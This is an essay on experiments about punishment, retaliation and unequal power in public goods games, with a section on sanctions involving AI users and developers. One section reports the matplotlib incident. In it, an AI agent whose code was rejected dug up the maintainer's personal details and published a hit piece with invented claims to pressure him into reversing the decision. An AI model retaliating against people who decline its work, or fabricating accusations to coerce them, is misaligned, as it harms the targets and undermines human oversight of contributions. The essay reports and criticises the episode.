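People seem to retaliate against punishment mostly because they are angry, though a calculating free rider might do so to make future punishment less likely. Kamei and Tabero (2025), in *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games*, had 168 students at the University of York play a game with a revenge stage, 48 individually and 120 in teams of three. Teams chatted for a minute before each decision, which left a written record of their reasons. Two people independently sorted the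 messages by motive, and the only motive that reliably predicted counter-punishment was an emotional reaction to having been punished.

Players also struck back at people who had punished them with good reason. When somebody retaliated, players who had punished a below-average contributor lost 1.9 units on average, and those who had punished a more generous player lost 2.6, a difference that could be due to chance. Teams behaved much like individuals, so discussing it with two teammates did not calm people. The chats show only what people were willing to write to teammates, but they are consistent with the evidence that anger also drives ordinary punishment.

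If anger drives retaliation, a punisher cannot count on targets to accept a fair fine, or to stop hitting back when it no longer benefits them. Potential punishers seem to know this. In a three-player experiment by Balafoutas and colleagues (2014), which Andrighetto and Solaz summarise, one player could take money from another and a bystander could then punish the taker. Bystanders punished much less when the taker could hit back, but takers did not take more.

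People in public places show the same reluctance. Balafoutas and Nikiforakis (2012) studied city residents who saw a stranger break a norm, and Engelmann and Nikiforakis cite their experiment as evidence that fear of counter-punishment is an important reason people don't intervene. A later field study by Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach, in which this fear grew with the severity of the violation, supports the same conclusion. Kamei and Putterman caution that these studies involve strangers in large cities. Members of a small cooperative or a shared irrigation scheme know one another, will meet again, and can support a member who speaks up.

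### The matplotlib incident

Volunteers who maintain open-source software fall somewhere between those cases. They know their fellow maintainers, but anyone on the internet can send them code. When Scott Shambaugh closed a contribution to matplotlib from the AI agent MJ Rathbun in February 2026, he did not know who was running it. He described what followed in four posts, beginning with *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

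The agent had proposed a small speed improvement that Shambaugh had found and written up himself. The project had reserved the task for new programmers to learn on, and its policy required every contribution to involve a person who understood the change. Shambaugh closed the agent's version on 10 or 11 February (reports differ). He noted that the agent's website identified it as an OpenClaw agent, and he said the task was "intended for human contributors" (quoted by Mossdorf in *WTF*). OpenClaw is free software for running AI agents on one's own computer, often with little supervision.

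The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words. It had looked through Shambaugh's code contributions to build a case that he was a hypocrite, and searched the internet for personal information about him. The post blamed his decision on insecurity and prejudice, and presented invented details as facts. According to The Register's *AI bot seemingly shames developer for rejected pull request* (2026), the agent linked to the post from the project's discussion page and added, "Judge the code, not the coder." Another post listed lessons from the episode, including to fight back. Other maintainers pointed the agent to the project's AI policy, and Shambaugh wrote a long reply explaining why the attack was unacceptable. The agent apologised within about a day.

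The refusal was a sanction only in a weak sense. It mainly blocked the contribution, but Shambaugh also expressed mild disapproval by publicly marking the contribution as a breach of the project's rules. In its post, the agent treated the refusal as an unfair punishment for being an AI. If that were right, the attack would resemble a contributor's retaliation for an undeserved fine. The rule did exclude agents because of what they are, but its purpose was to bring in people who might stay on and become maintainers, which an agent would not do however good its code was.

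The attack fits the definition of counter-punishment more closely than the refusal fits the definition of punishment. It harmed Shambaugh because of his decision. It also pressured him to reverse that decision, which counter-punishment in the laboratory cannot do because the fine has already taken effect. Shambaugh describes the attack as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code.

The agent's side lost very little by retaliating. Shambaugh worked out from the agent's public activity records that it published the attack 8 hours into a 59-hour stretch of nearly continuous work, and it carried on submitting code elsewhere. The agent did not get its code accepted, but it had little to lose there either. Shambaugh explains that the maintainers later decided the improvement was too fragile to be worth including, whoever had written it.

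Shambaugh spent hours that day writing a public response. About a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side. The technology site Ars Technica then published an article about the incident that attributed to him quotations he had never written, and later admitted that they came from an AI tool. The agent did not produce those quotations, but they would not have been published without its attack. Shambaugh thinks he was unusually well prepared, because he understood how such agents worked and had already removed much of his personal information from the internet. A maintainer with less time or more to hide might have given in. The experiments suggest that the damage would appear as others becoming slower to refuse agents, but we cannot tell from this incident alone whether that has happened.

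The comments fit the experimental results on open records. Shambaugh noticed that people generally sided with the agent if they had come straight to its blog, but not if they had read his account or the full discussion. Those who saw only the agent's complaint couldn't tell whether the refusal was fair.

In its apology, the agent admitted that it had "crossed a line" and promised to read projects' guidelines and to write about the work instead of the people. Shambaugh found no further attacks, so the criticism may have changed its behaviour. But language models produce apologies easily, so this one is weak evidence of a lasting change. According to its configuration file, the agent started each session afresh and relied on its files for memory, so any lesson would last only if it was saved there. Its operator had also told it to "act more professional" after it reported the negative reaction,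 so either that instruction or the maintainers' criticism could account for the better behaviour.

The operator came forward anonymously about six days after the attack and called the project a social experiment. In messages that Shambaugh published, the operator denied having ordered the attack or read it in advance. In one sentence the operator wrote "did tell it what to say", though the context suggests a missing "not". The operator claimed to have mostly sent replies of five to ten words, such as an instruction to respond to comments without asking first. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the operator apologised to Shambaugh, who found the apology half-hearted.

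The operator also shared the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to back down, not to let people intimidate it, and not to be an "asshole". The agent could edit this file itself, and the operator claimed not to know when the line about not backing down had appeared. Outsiders can't check any of this because there are no public logs of the exchanges between the operator and the agent. Based on clues such as the timing and writing style of the posts, Shambaugh personally estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20 percent chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5 percent chance that a person only pretended to be an agent.

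Even on the most innocent account, the operator let the agent run for six days after the attack. The operator had also switched between AI models from several companies, so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. The punishers in the Zurich experiment were anonymous, but here the agent could look up the person who had refused it, while the person responsible for the agent stayed hidden. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account then became inactive.

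## Antisocial punishment: when cooperators are punished

Counter-punishment means fining a contributor who has fined a free rider. Players sometimes also fine contributors who have punished no one, and in some places they do this so often that punishment no longer raises cooperation.

Punishment is antisocial when the target contributed at least as much as the punisher. If Ana contributes 5 units and Ben contributes 15, it is antisocial for Ana to fine Ben. If both contribute 10, it is antisocial for either to fine the other.

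The definition compares the two players' contributions and ignores motives. It covers a player who gives nothing and fines another who gives nothing. It also covers a player who gives 10 and fines someone who gave 12 in the hope that they will give 20 next time, although that fine might help the group. Some researchers instead count fines on anyone who gave more than the group's average. Andrews (2024) notes in *Who punishes?* that this measure leads to similar results.

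Antisocial fines weaken deterrence even when free riders pay fines too. As with the faulty records in Ambrus and Greiner's experiment, deterrence depends on how much more free riders pay in fines than contributors do. Suppose that free riding gains a player 12 units, as in the Zurich game, and costs 15 in fines. If contributors pay no fines, a selfish player earns 3 units more by contributing. If contributors lose 6 units to antisocial punishment, contributing saves only 9 in fines, and a selfish player earns 3 units more by free riding.

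### The same game in 16 cities

Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran one experiment with 1,120 university students in 16 cities. The students played in fixed groups of four, with the usual endowment of 20 and return of 0.4, for ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. The punishing power was 3, and nobody learned who had punished them. Average contributions in nine of the cities were:

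| City | Without punishment | With punishment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 | +8.7 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 | +6.2 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 | +9.2 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 | +5.9 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 | +2.0 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 | −0.1 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 | +1.7 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 | −0.7 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 | −0.7 |

The option to punish raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities, though in some of these the evidence was weak, and made no significant difference in the other five. It also widened the differences between cities. Average contributions ranged from 4.9 to 11.5 without punishment and from 5.7 to 18.0 with it. A city's contributions without punishment were a poor predictor of its contributions with it. Students in Muscat contributed slightly more than students in Boston when nobody could punish, but little more than half as much when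 everybody could.

The cities differed only slightly in how harshly students fined free riders. They differed more in antisocial punishment, which was rare in Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham. In some other cities, students fined people who gave at least as much as they did just as harshly as people who gave less. The more antisocial punishment a city had, the less its students contributed in the rounds with punishment. The rank correlation was −0.90, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. Low contributors also responded less to fines in cities with more antisocial punishment, perhaps because they saw that giving more would not protect them from being fined.

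The link also holds within cities, so it isn't just a difference between countries. Compared with other groups in the same city, groups whose average antisocial punishment was one point higher contributed about 1.3 units less over the last nine rounds, after allowing for how much members gave at the start and how much they fined free riders. The direction of causation is less clear. Cities where students contributed little in the first round, before anyone had been fined, went on to have more antisocial punishment. Low cooperation may encourage such punishment, or the students may have expected it and so contributed less.

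There is some evidence that people do anticipate antisocial punishment. *Homo homini lupus?*, a research review by Sylwester, Herrmann and Bryson (2013), describes a later experiment in which Russian and Swiss participants played only one round. Both groups accurately predicted the level of antisocial punishment. Being able to punish raised contributions in Switzerland and lowered them in Russia, mainly because the most generous Russians gave less.

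A minority of players causes most of the harm. In *Uncovering the Heterogeneity behind Cross-Cultural Variation in Antisocial Punishment*, Bruhin, Janizzi and Thöni (2019) statistically sorted the 1,120 students by how they punished. About 65 percent fined only free riders, and 35 percent fined both free riders and cooperators. The published version, Bruhin and colleagues (2020), first sets aside the 17.7 percent of students who never punished, and reports that 30.3 percent fined both. In the earlier version, the share who fined both was about 20 percent in the English-speaking, northern European and East Asian samples, and between 44 and 59 percent in the Arabic-speaking and formerly communist ones. If groups form at random, a player has a 49 percent chance of having at least one such person among three partners when the share is 20 percent, and an 88 percent chance when it is 50 percent.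 Groups made up entirely of such players earned 41 percent less than groups with none.

Andrews found in the same data that, despite antisocial punishment, people who contributed more were fined less in nearly every city. In Riyadh and Muscat, how much people contributed made no significant difference to their fines, so the fines gave them little incentive to contribute more.

### Civic norms and the rule of law

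Herrmann and colleagues compared punishment in the game with measures of civic norms and the rule of law in the country where it was played. The measure of civic norms comes from the World Values Survey, which asks people how justified it is to evade taxes, claim benefits fraudulently or dodge fares. The rule of law measure combines indicators of how much people trust and obey the rules, including the quality of the courts and police.

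Students in countries with stronger civic norms fined free riders more and cooperators less. Students in countries with a stronger rule of law also fined cooperators less, but did not fine free riders significantly more. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that informal sanctions probably work better where the law works well. If so, social sanctions are a poor replacement for missing laws, because people punish cooperators more where the rule of law is weaker.

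The evidence for this is fairly thin. The analysis draws on thousands of punishment decisions, but they come from only 15 countries (two of the cities are Swiss). It treats each group of four as independent evidence, although all the groups in a country share the same score for civic norms and the rule of law, so it probably makes the results look more certain than they are. Other national traits also follow the same pattern. Sylwester and colleagues list democracy, income per person, individualism and acceptance of inequality, and note that it is hard to tell which of them matters.

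The samples are also small and unrepresentative, with between 40 and 152 students each, recruited because they were easy to reach. A study in urban and rural Russia, which Sylwester and colleagues review, is somewhat reassuring because antisocial punishment there was high regardless of age group or region. But the table is not a ranking of national character, and a different experiment with different people could easily reorder it.

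*The Behavioural Mechanisms of Voluntary Cooperation in WEIRD and Non-WEIRD Societies* (Weber, Beranek and colleagues, 2021) reports a different experiment, in which 360 people in the United States, Britain, Morocco and Turkey played a single round at power 2. Antisocial punishment differed little between the four countries. Participants in the United States and Britain contributed more, mainly because they expected the others to contribute more. If people in some countries simply had a taste for punishing cooperators, it should have shown up in this game too.

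### Why people punish cooperators

Revenge is the simplest explanation. People who have been fined may blame the high contributors and hit back at them, as some players in Zurich seem to have done. Herrmann and colleagues checked whether students who had been fined in one round did more antisocial punishment in the next. They clearly did in the sample as a whole, but when each city was analysed separately, the effect was clear in seven, weak in two and not statistically significant in the other seven. The small differences that Weber and colleagues found also fit this explanation, because in a single round nobody has an earlier fine to avenge.

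Revenge explains the Russian one-round games less well, since people there fined contributors more than the Swiss did without having been fined first. Some may have expected a fine and retaliated in advance. Culture could also affect how readily people take revenge. *The cultural foundations of cooperation enforcement* (Otto, 2026) compares 128 preindustrial societies and 272 regions of present-day countries. Revenge was more common where people believed that an insult or injury damages the victim's honour until the victim responds. However, the study covers revenge in general, not fines on cooperators.

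Another possible motive is competition for status. At power 3, each unit spent on a fine gains the punisher 2 units relative to the target. For someone who wants to get ahead, fining a cooperator works as well as fining a free rider. Sylwester and colleagues favour this explanation, and argue that such behaviour is most beneficial where rank makes a large difference to people's lives.

If they are right, antisocial punishment should vanish at power 1, where both players lose the same amount. It did in a Swiss experiment they review. In Egas and Riedl's experiment, however, it made up about a fifth of all punishments at power 1, compared with 28 percent when punishment was cheap. Even when punishers had to pay three times what their targets lost, 13 percent of punishments were antisocial. Wanting to be ahead cannot explain those, because each one worsened the punisher's position relative to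 the target.

Sylwester and colleagues also cite an experiment by Masclet and others in which players could send reprimands that cost nobody any money. Players reprimanded people who gave less than they did, but there were no antisocial reprimands. People who fine cooperators therefore seem to want to hurt them financially rather than tell them off. Both rivals and avengers would want this, so the result doesn't settle which explanation is better. It suggests that disapproval is aimed at cooperators less often than fines are, although the effect of reprimands on contributions faded over time in that experiment.

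People may also dislike those who set a high standard, because a very generous member makes everyone else look mean. In an American study by Parks and Stone, which the same review describes, participants voted to expel both the most selfish members of a group and members who gave a lot and took little. Antisocial fines are rare in the United States, so a group can turn against its most generous members in other ways. However, dislike of generosity explains the fines in the 16 cities poorly. In most of them, the more a player had given, the less antisocial punishment they received. If players had resented generosity, they would have punished the most generous players most.

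Revenge is the motive for antisocial punishment with the most direct support, at least in games with several rounds. The motive matters because different motives call for different remedies. Hiding punishers' identities protects them from deliberate retaliation, but angry targets then have to guess who punished them, and they often blame a cooperator who didn't.

### Paid punishers

In *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, Alam and Rai (2025) studied how people behave when they have reason to distrust the punisher. In their game, one player received $20 and chose whether to keep it all or split it equally with a second player. A third player could then take away $5 or $10 of the first player's money, whether or not the first player had split it. Only some of these punishers received a bonus for each fine.

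In the first experiment, 950 people chose once whether to split the money. Around 58 percent did so when there was no punisher, 59 percent when the punisher was unpaid, and only 49 percent when the punisher was paid.

The second experiment had 668 participants and 12 rounds. Paid punishers earned 5 cents per fine, and the other players knew about the bonus but not how small it was. Paid punishers fined selfish players 72 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for unpaid punishers. They also fined fair players 23 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent. Sharing fell sharply under paid punishers but stayed roughly level under unpaid ones.

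The extra fines on fair players can't fully explain why people shared less when punishers were paid. When the fine was $10, selfish players lost an average of $5.10 to unpaid punishers and fair players lost $0.80, a gap of $4.30. With paid punishers, they lost $7.20 and $2.30, a gap of $4.90. People therefore had slightly more financial reason to share when the punisher was paid, though both gaps were well below the $10 they gained by keeping everything. Sharing also fell in the very first round with paid punishers, before those punishers had fined anybody, so people were reacting to what they expected of someone who profits from fines.

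Experiencing fair punishment did not fully correct that expectation. In a third experiment, with 994 people, the computer always fined selfish players and never fined fair ones. One group believed they were facing a real punisher who was paid, and the other believed the punisher was unpaid. Sharing increased over eight rounds in both groups, but the gap between them did not close.

Changing the rules worked better. In the fourth experiment, 1,011 people played once, and some of them learned that the punisher could fine only players who had kept everything. This increased sharing whether or not the punisher was paid, but the increase was larger with paid punishers and removed the harm that payment had done. The new rule both protected fair players from fines and made clear what the fines were for, and Alam and Rai acknowledge that they cannot separate these two effects.

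People did not foresee this. Alam and Rai let 399 people in the second player's position choose what kind of punisher to have, and told them to aim for the highest earnings. The most popular choice, at 42.5 percent, was a paid punisher. Judging by the first experiment, people who chose a paid punisher with the larger fine could expect to earn $4.73, while those who chose no punisher could expect $5.84. Demand for tougher enforcement is therefore weak evidence that it will help.

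All the participants were Americans recruited online, and splitting $20 differs from contributing to a common pot, although Alam and Rai repeated the basic result in a public goods game. The experiments still add a requirement to the deterrence condition. The fine for breaking the rule must be large enough, and people must also be able to trust that they will be safe if they keep it. People could feel the same distrust toward an official who abuses the power to punish, or a campaign group that raises money by attacking companies.

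### Punishing people for using a language model

People who use AI already face some punishment from others. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (Niszczota and Grützner, 2026), people in Britain counted emojis in five picture grids for a bonus of up to £1. Some could press a button to see the answer from a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. A second group of 491 people, chosen to represent the British population, then decided whether to pay to destroy part of these workers' bonuses, at a punishing power of 5. All the workers they judged had solved every grid and earned the full £1.

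| Grids solved with the model's help | Bonus destroyed, use observed | Bonus destroyed, use self-reported |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.7% | 11.5% |
| One | 13.7% | 14.9% |
| Three | 24.6% | 23.8% |
| All five | 35.8% | 32.3% |

Participants varied widely around these averages. At least half destroyed no more than 20 percent of the bonus of workers who had used the model for every grid, while some destroyed all of it. Participants also destroyed about 10 percent of the bonus of workers who had never had access to the model, so some of the destruction had nothing to do with AI.

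This behaviour differs from antisocial punishment in public goods games, although the paper's title calls it antisocial. There was no common pot, so nobody had contributed more or less than anybody else. Whether the punished workers had done anything wrong depends on the rule. The experimenters had provided the button and using it took nothing from anyone, so by that standard the workers followed the rules and lost money for using it.

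Many participants seem to have been enforcing another rule, that people should earn their money by their own effort. This explanation fits the pattern of fines much better than spite does. The fines rose steadily with use of the model and were higher for workers whom participants considered lazy. Envy of the workers' earnings cannot explain the increase, because every worker had earned the same bonus.

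But the norm they were enforcing is in dispute. Participants who regularly used language models increased their fines less steeply as the other person's use rose. They may have disagreed that getting help was wrong, or been reluctant to condemn something they do too. The task was also only tedious counting, which may have made effort seem unusually important. People might care more about the quality of the result if the task were to write a report or a computer program.

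Workers who honestly reported that they had not used the model lost slightly more than workers who were seen not to use it, apparently because some participants did not believe them. The difference was under two percentage points but statistically significant. But heavy users who admitted their use lost slightly less than heavy users whose use was observed.

### Sanctions on AI developers when the norm is in dispute

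Alam and Rai suggest that punishment works especially badly in groups with strong moral disagreements, because the targets will suspect the punishers' motives. They did not test this directly, but it is consistent with an earlier finding by Nikiforakis, Noussair and Wilkening that punishment provokes more retaliation when players can reasonably disagree about how much each should contribute.

Companies that develop AI face such disagreements, for example over whether to publish a model's weights, the files that allow anyone to run and modify it. Some people consider publication a contribution to science and a check on corporate power, while others consider it reckless. Suppose that publishing would cost a developer $10 million in sales to people who object, and that not publishing would cost it $8 million in sales to people who object to secrecy. The developer would lose at least $8 million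 either way, and whichever group boycotted would go without the product. But the two threatened boycotts would mostly offset each other, giving the developer only a $2 million reason not to publish.

A developer in this position may also conclude that critics will attack it whatever it does. Its managers then have little reason to listen even to criticism that most people would support. They can dismiss the critics as competitors, ideologues or attention seekers, much as Alam and Rai's players distrusted anyone who was paid to punish.

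Sanctions can penalise the more careful company. A developer that tests its models for dangerous behaviour and publishes the results gives critics evidence to use against it, while one that doesn't test has no such results to publish. If the public boycotts the developer that tested and ignores the one that didn't, it punishes the company that contributed more. Other developers will probably respond by testing less or withholding what they find.

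Agreement on a narrow rule would help more than general indignation. People who disagree about publishing model weights might still agree that a company must not falsify its safety tests or conceal a serious accident. Critics could also copy the rule that worked in Alam and Rai's fourth experiment by committing in advance not to penalise a company merely for reporting a problem promptly. To keep that promise, they would need to know which companies had reported promptly. The case of the workers whose honest reports were disbelieved suggests that a company's own word would not be enough. Outside inspectors could supply the evidence if both the companies and their critics trusted them.

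## Unequal punishing power and players who cannot be punished

In nearly all the experiments described so far, group members had equal power to punish one another. Outside the laboratory, some people and organisations are much stronger than others, and the weaker ones consider this before they object. *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment* (Bone, Wallace and colleagues, 2015) cites a field study in which both men and women were more likely to confront a woman than a man for dropping litter.

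Players can have unequal power in three ways. A player may hit harder, taking more from a target for each unit spent. A player may be harder to hurt, because others can take less from them. Or a player may be immune, because others can take nothing from them. Hitting hard and being hard to hurt often go together, but not always. A whistleblower with damaging documents can do a company great harm but is easy to harm in return. An anonymous account with no money or reputation is hard to hurt, though it may have little power over anyone.

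How much a player stands to lose depends on the power of the others:

most that a group can take from a player = punishing power × points available, added up over everyone who can punish that player

Suppose four players each have 10 points to spend at power 2. The other three can then take up to 3 × 2 × 10 = 60 units from any one of them. If one player's power rises to 5 and everyone else's falls to 1, the average is still 2, but a weak player can now lose up to (5 + 1 + 1) × 10 = 70 units and the strong player only (1 + 1 + 1) × 10 = 30. Those 30 units are still well above the gain of 12 from free riding in the Zurich game, so the weak players can deter the strong one if each of them is willing to spend 4 points. They can take nothing from an immune player, however much they are willing to spend.

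### One strong player among three weak ones

Nikiforakis, Normann and Wallace (2010), in *Asymmetric Enforcement of Cooperation in a Social Dilemma*, studied groups of four in which one player had more punishing power than the other three, who were equally weak. The experiment included four such arrangements, with smaller and larger gaps in power, and two in which all four players had the same power.

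There were good reasons to expect either result. Nikiforakis and colleagues note that a strong player can discipline a free rider alone, whereas equal players may have to act together. It is also obvious who should punish, so it is harder for everyone to leave the job to someone else. Axelrod had argued that a few very powerful actors can establish a pattern of behaviour even if nobody else punishes. But the strong player has less to fear from punishment and may free ride, and players who match what others give may then give less too. The group also depends on one person who may not be willing to punish.

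Unequal groups cooperated about as well as equal groups with the same average power, and earned about as much. Strong players punished more than weak ones and earned more. According to the published paper, strong and weak players contributed similar amounts. If so, strong players can only have earned more by losing less to fines, since everyone shared the same pot and strong players spent more on punishing. But in an earlier version, a 2007 working paper, the same three economists reported that strong players contributed less than weak ones. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how groups with a strong member do as a whole than about whether that member contributes a fair share.

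The design also left out much of what makes strong people intimidating. As Bone and colleagues point out, players did not learn who had punished them, so a weak player could fine the strong one without fear of being singled out in the next round. An employee who reports a manager usually lacks that protection. The results show that a group can tolerate a member who imposes larger fines, but they do not show that it can tolerate one who uses them to silence critics.

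A group need not suffer even when only one member can punish. *Constraining Free Riding in Public Goods Games* reports that such groups sustained as much cooperation as groups in which everyone could punish, and earned more.

### Pairs of unequal strength

In a pair, the target of a fine knows who imposed it and can retaliate. Bone and colleagues used pairs in their 2015 experiment and again in Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2016), *Power Asymmetries and Punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma with Variable Cooperative Investment*. They expected punishment to work best when the strong punish the weak, as it seems to among cleaner fish. These fish eat parasites off the skin of larger client fish, often in pairs of one male and one female. They prefer the client's mucus, but biting it off can make the client leave. When the female bites, the larger male chases her, and she cooperates more the next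 time they work together. She never punishes him or retaliates.

Each experiment had 120 participants at University College London. Half were weak, with a punishing power of 1. The other half were strong, with a power of 4 in 2015 and 6 in 2016. Everyone played 50 rounds with a partner of the same strength and 50 with a partner of the other strength, without knowing when a game would end. Either player could sit out a round, which cancelled it for both.

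In a 2015 experiment, paired players each chose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperated, each earned 1 unit, and if both defected, they earned nothing. If only one defected, the defector gained 3 units and the cooperator lost 2. Each player could then pay 1 unit to fine the other.

In a 2016 study, paired players each chose how many seconds to cooperate, from zero to five. Both earned 1 unit for every second until one of them stopped. Whoever chose the shorter time also received a 6-unit bonus, which the two split if they tied. Two players who both chose five seconds earned 8 units each. If one chose four seconds instead, that player earned 10 and the other earned 4.

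Because everyone met both kinds of partner, the results separate the effect of being able to hit harder from the effect of being easier to hurt:

| Player | With a weak partner | With a strong partner |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, 2015 | cooperated in 70% of rounds | 77% |
| Strong, 2015 | 78% | 84% |
| Weak, 2016 | median of 2.51 seconds | 3.32 seconds |
| Strong, 2016 | 3.24 seconds | 3.85 seconds |

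In the 2015 results, people cooperated 6 or 7 percentage points more often when their partner could hurt them more, regardless of their own strength. This is what deterrence predicts. The 2016 results followed the same pattern, though the statistical evidence was fairly weak.

Strong players also cooperated more than weak players who faced the same kind of partner, though the reason is less clear. They may have felt safer cooperating because they could punish exploitation effectively, or they may have been responding to partners who cooperated out of caution. In pairs of one strong and one weak player, the strong player cooperated as much as the weak one.

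The threat of a fine seems to have mattered more than being fined. In the 2015 experiment, defecting on a cooperative partner gained a player 2 units. When a weak player defected on a strong player who had cooperated, the strong player fined them 59 percent of the time, so the weak player could expect to lose about 0.59 × 4 = 2.4 units, slightly more than the gain. But players who were fined did not become more cooperative. After defecting on a cooperative partner, weak players cooperated in the next round 35 percent of the time if the partner had fined them and 43 percent if not, a difference that could be due to chance. For strong players with weak partners, the figures were 61 and 59 percent.

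The partner's move in the previous round made far more difference. Players who had just defected switched to cooperation 48 percent of the time if their partner had cooperated, and 10 percent if their partner had also defected. When a partner cooperated and also imposed a fine, the fine brought no further benefit, and between two strong players it seems to have backfired. Those who paid a fine cooperated in the next round 22 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for those who did not.

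This last comparison may be biased, because players chose whom to fine and may have picked the most stubborn defectors. The experimenters assigned strength at random, so there is better evidence that a strong partner makes people cooperate than that fines do nothing.

In the 2015 experiment, nobody retaliated against a weak punisher, a surprising result but one based on little data. Bone and colleagues counted a fine as retaliation if a player who had been fined for defecting then fined the same partner in the next round, even though the partner had cooperated in that round. Players had only 107 opportunities to do this. Against strong punishers, weak players retaliated 21 percent of the time and strong players 24 percent. Judging by the standard errors, there were about 20 acts of retaliation in all, and perhaps two dozen chances to retaliate against a weak punisher.

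That zero doesn't support a strong conclusion. In the 2016 experiment, people retaliated in every kind of pair, and neither their own strength nor their partner's clearly affected how readily they did so. Neither experiment found the pattern suggested by the cleaner fish research, in which the weak don't dare to retaliate against the strong.

If people really do resent strong punishers more, it may be because strong players' fines look like attempts to get ahead. In the 2015 study, each fine gained a strong player 3 units relative to the target, while a weak player gained nothing. Bone and colleagues suggest that targets may regard a strong player's fine as competitive and therefore illegitimate. They cite an experiment in which senior workers could tell junior partners how much to invest and punish them for disobeying. The juniors refused when they could see that the seniors were exploiting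 them, and complied more when they did not know exactly how much the seniors earned.

Some weak players avoided strong partners instead of giving in to them or fighting back. Weak players sat out 19 percent of rounds with strong partners in 2015 and 7 percent in 2016, compared with 4 and 1 percent for the strong players they faced. Weak players were more likely to sit out after a fine. Strong punishers therefore drove some partners away, which in a real market might mean losing customers or suppliers.

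### A player whom nobody can fine

Weak players in these experiments could still punish strong ones, but a study run at Indiana University and the University of East Anglia made one player impossible to punish. Its 84 groups of four stayed together for 20 rounds. In each round, players received 10 tokens to keep or contribute, at a return of 0.4, and then 6 more to keep or spend on punishment at power 3.

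The groups differed in who could punish whom. In the first arrangement, all players could punish one another, and in the second, nobody could punish. In the third, three players could punish one another, while the remaining player could neither punish nor be punished. In the fourth, the group split into two pairs, and players could punish only their partner. Everyone benefited from the same pot and saw every contribution and fine. The researchers ran the third and fourth arrangements with both a lower and a higher maximum fine.

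| Who could punish | Most a punishable player could lose per round | Average contribution, out of 10 | Average earnings per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 3.1 | 17.9 |
| Everyone | 18 | 6.5 | 17.4 |
| Three of the four, lower limit | 12 | 5.0 | 16.7 |
| Three of the four, higher limit | 18 | 5.9 | 17.8 |
| Separate pairs, lower limit | 6 | 3.7 | 17.1 |
| Separate pairs, higher limit | 18 | 4.2 | 16.8 |

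A player gained 6 by keeping all 10 tokens, so even the lowest limit allowed a fine that cancelled the gain. But pairs contributed hardly more than groups without punishment, and tripling the limit made no significant difference. The number of people who can punish a free rider seems to matter more than how large a fine each can impose. A free rider in a pair goes unpunished if the only person who can fine them would rather not pay to do it, while in a group with two or three possible punishers, one who is willing may be enough.

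Larger fines may still have changed how people reacted. For each punishment token they had received in the previous round, players contributed about 0.4 tokens less in pairs with the lower limit and about 0.3 tokens more in pairs with the higher limit. Small fines may annoy people without giving them much reason to change, but these fines were not assigned at random either, so the difference could have other causes.

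In the groups with an immune member, that player contributed 3.85 tokens per round on average, and the other three contributed 5.89 each. The immune player's contributions fell markedly over the game, but their average was still slightly higher than the average in groups where nobody could punish. Immune players therefore contributed roughly what they would have without any punishment, even though the rest of their group contributed much more.

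The immune player earned 20.75 tokens per round, and each of the others earned 15.98. About 2.0 tokens of this 4.8-token gap came from free riding, because the immune player contributed that much less. The remaining 2.7 tokens are what punishment cost each of the other three players, including both the tokens they spent on fining others and the fines they received. The immune player paid none of this cost but still benefited from the cooperation that punishment sustained.

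The other three players earned less than the 17.9 tokens that players averaged in groups without punishment, while the immune player earned more. In effect, the three paid to punish one another, and the player they could not punish benefited. Total group earnings did not differ reliably between these arrangements, so the experiment is better evidence of who gained than of whether the group as a whole lost.

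Even so, the other three kept contributing. Their average of 5.89 was not significantly lower than the 6.50 in groups where everyone could punish, but with 26 groups of one kind and 17 of the other, the comparison could easily miss a moderate drop. They responded only weakly to the immune player, giving about 0.1 tokens less in the next round for each token by which they had out-contributed that player, compared with about 0.4 less for each token by which they had out-contributed the other two. They apparently judged how much to give mainly by what players subject to the same rules gave.

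The other three players were also better off if they all kept contributing. When three players each contribute a token, each gets back 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 tokens, so they gain even if the fourth gives nothing. With two immune free riders, if the remaining two each contributed a token, each would get back only 0.8 tokens, so they would do better to stop. The group's tolerance of one immune member is therefore weak evidence of what would happen with several.

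### Immune players who can still punish

The immune player in that study had no power over anyone. *Decoupling cooperation and punishment in humans shows that punishment is not an altruistic trait* (Burton-Chellew and Guerin, 2021) examined people who could punish others and were themselves immune to punishment. The experiment had 420 participants at the University of Lausanne, a minority of whom were immune. The study plan, *Punishment & Immunity* (Burton, 2019), called for six rounds in groups of four, with the same people never grouped together twice.

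The purpose was to separate the fear of fines from the wish to match what others give. An immune player sees the others' high contributions but cannot be fined, so someone who contributes because others do should keep contributing.

On average, immune players learned to stop cooperating, despite the high contributions around them. This counts against the idea that most people will do their part as long as others do theirs. It doesn't show that nobody will, since a minority may have kept contributing. "Learned" could also describe more than one process. Some players may have discovered only gradually that keeping their money paid better, while others may have understood this from the start and lost their scruples with practice.

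Many of the immune players still punished others, which Burton-Chellew and Guerin call hypocritical. They may have wanted to end up with more than the others, or sincerely disapproved of free riding by everyone but themselves. Revenge is an unlikely motive, because nobody could have fined them before. They also had no future fines to deter, and they could not expect to profit from reforming a free rider they would never meet again.

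Fines from players who contribute nothing are always antisocial, but they can still give people a reason to contribute if they fall mainly on those who contribute least. A tax inspector who cheats on his own taxes can still make other people pay theirs. However, people may stop accepting the fines as enforcement of a shared rule. In the 2015 pairs experiment, a fine from a partner who had also defected had no meaningful effect on whether the target cooperated in the next round. Fines from cooperative partners did not help either, so this is only weak evidence that the punisher's hypocrisy made the fines ineffective.

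### How laboratory power differs from real power

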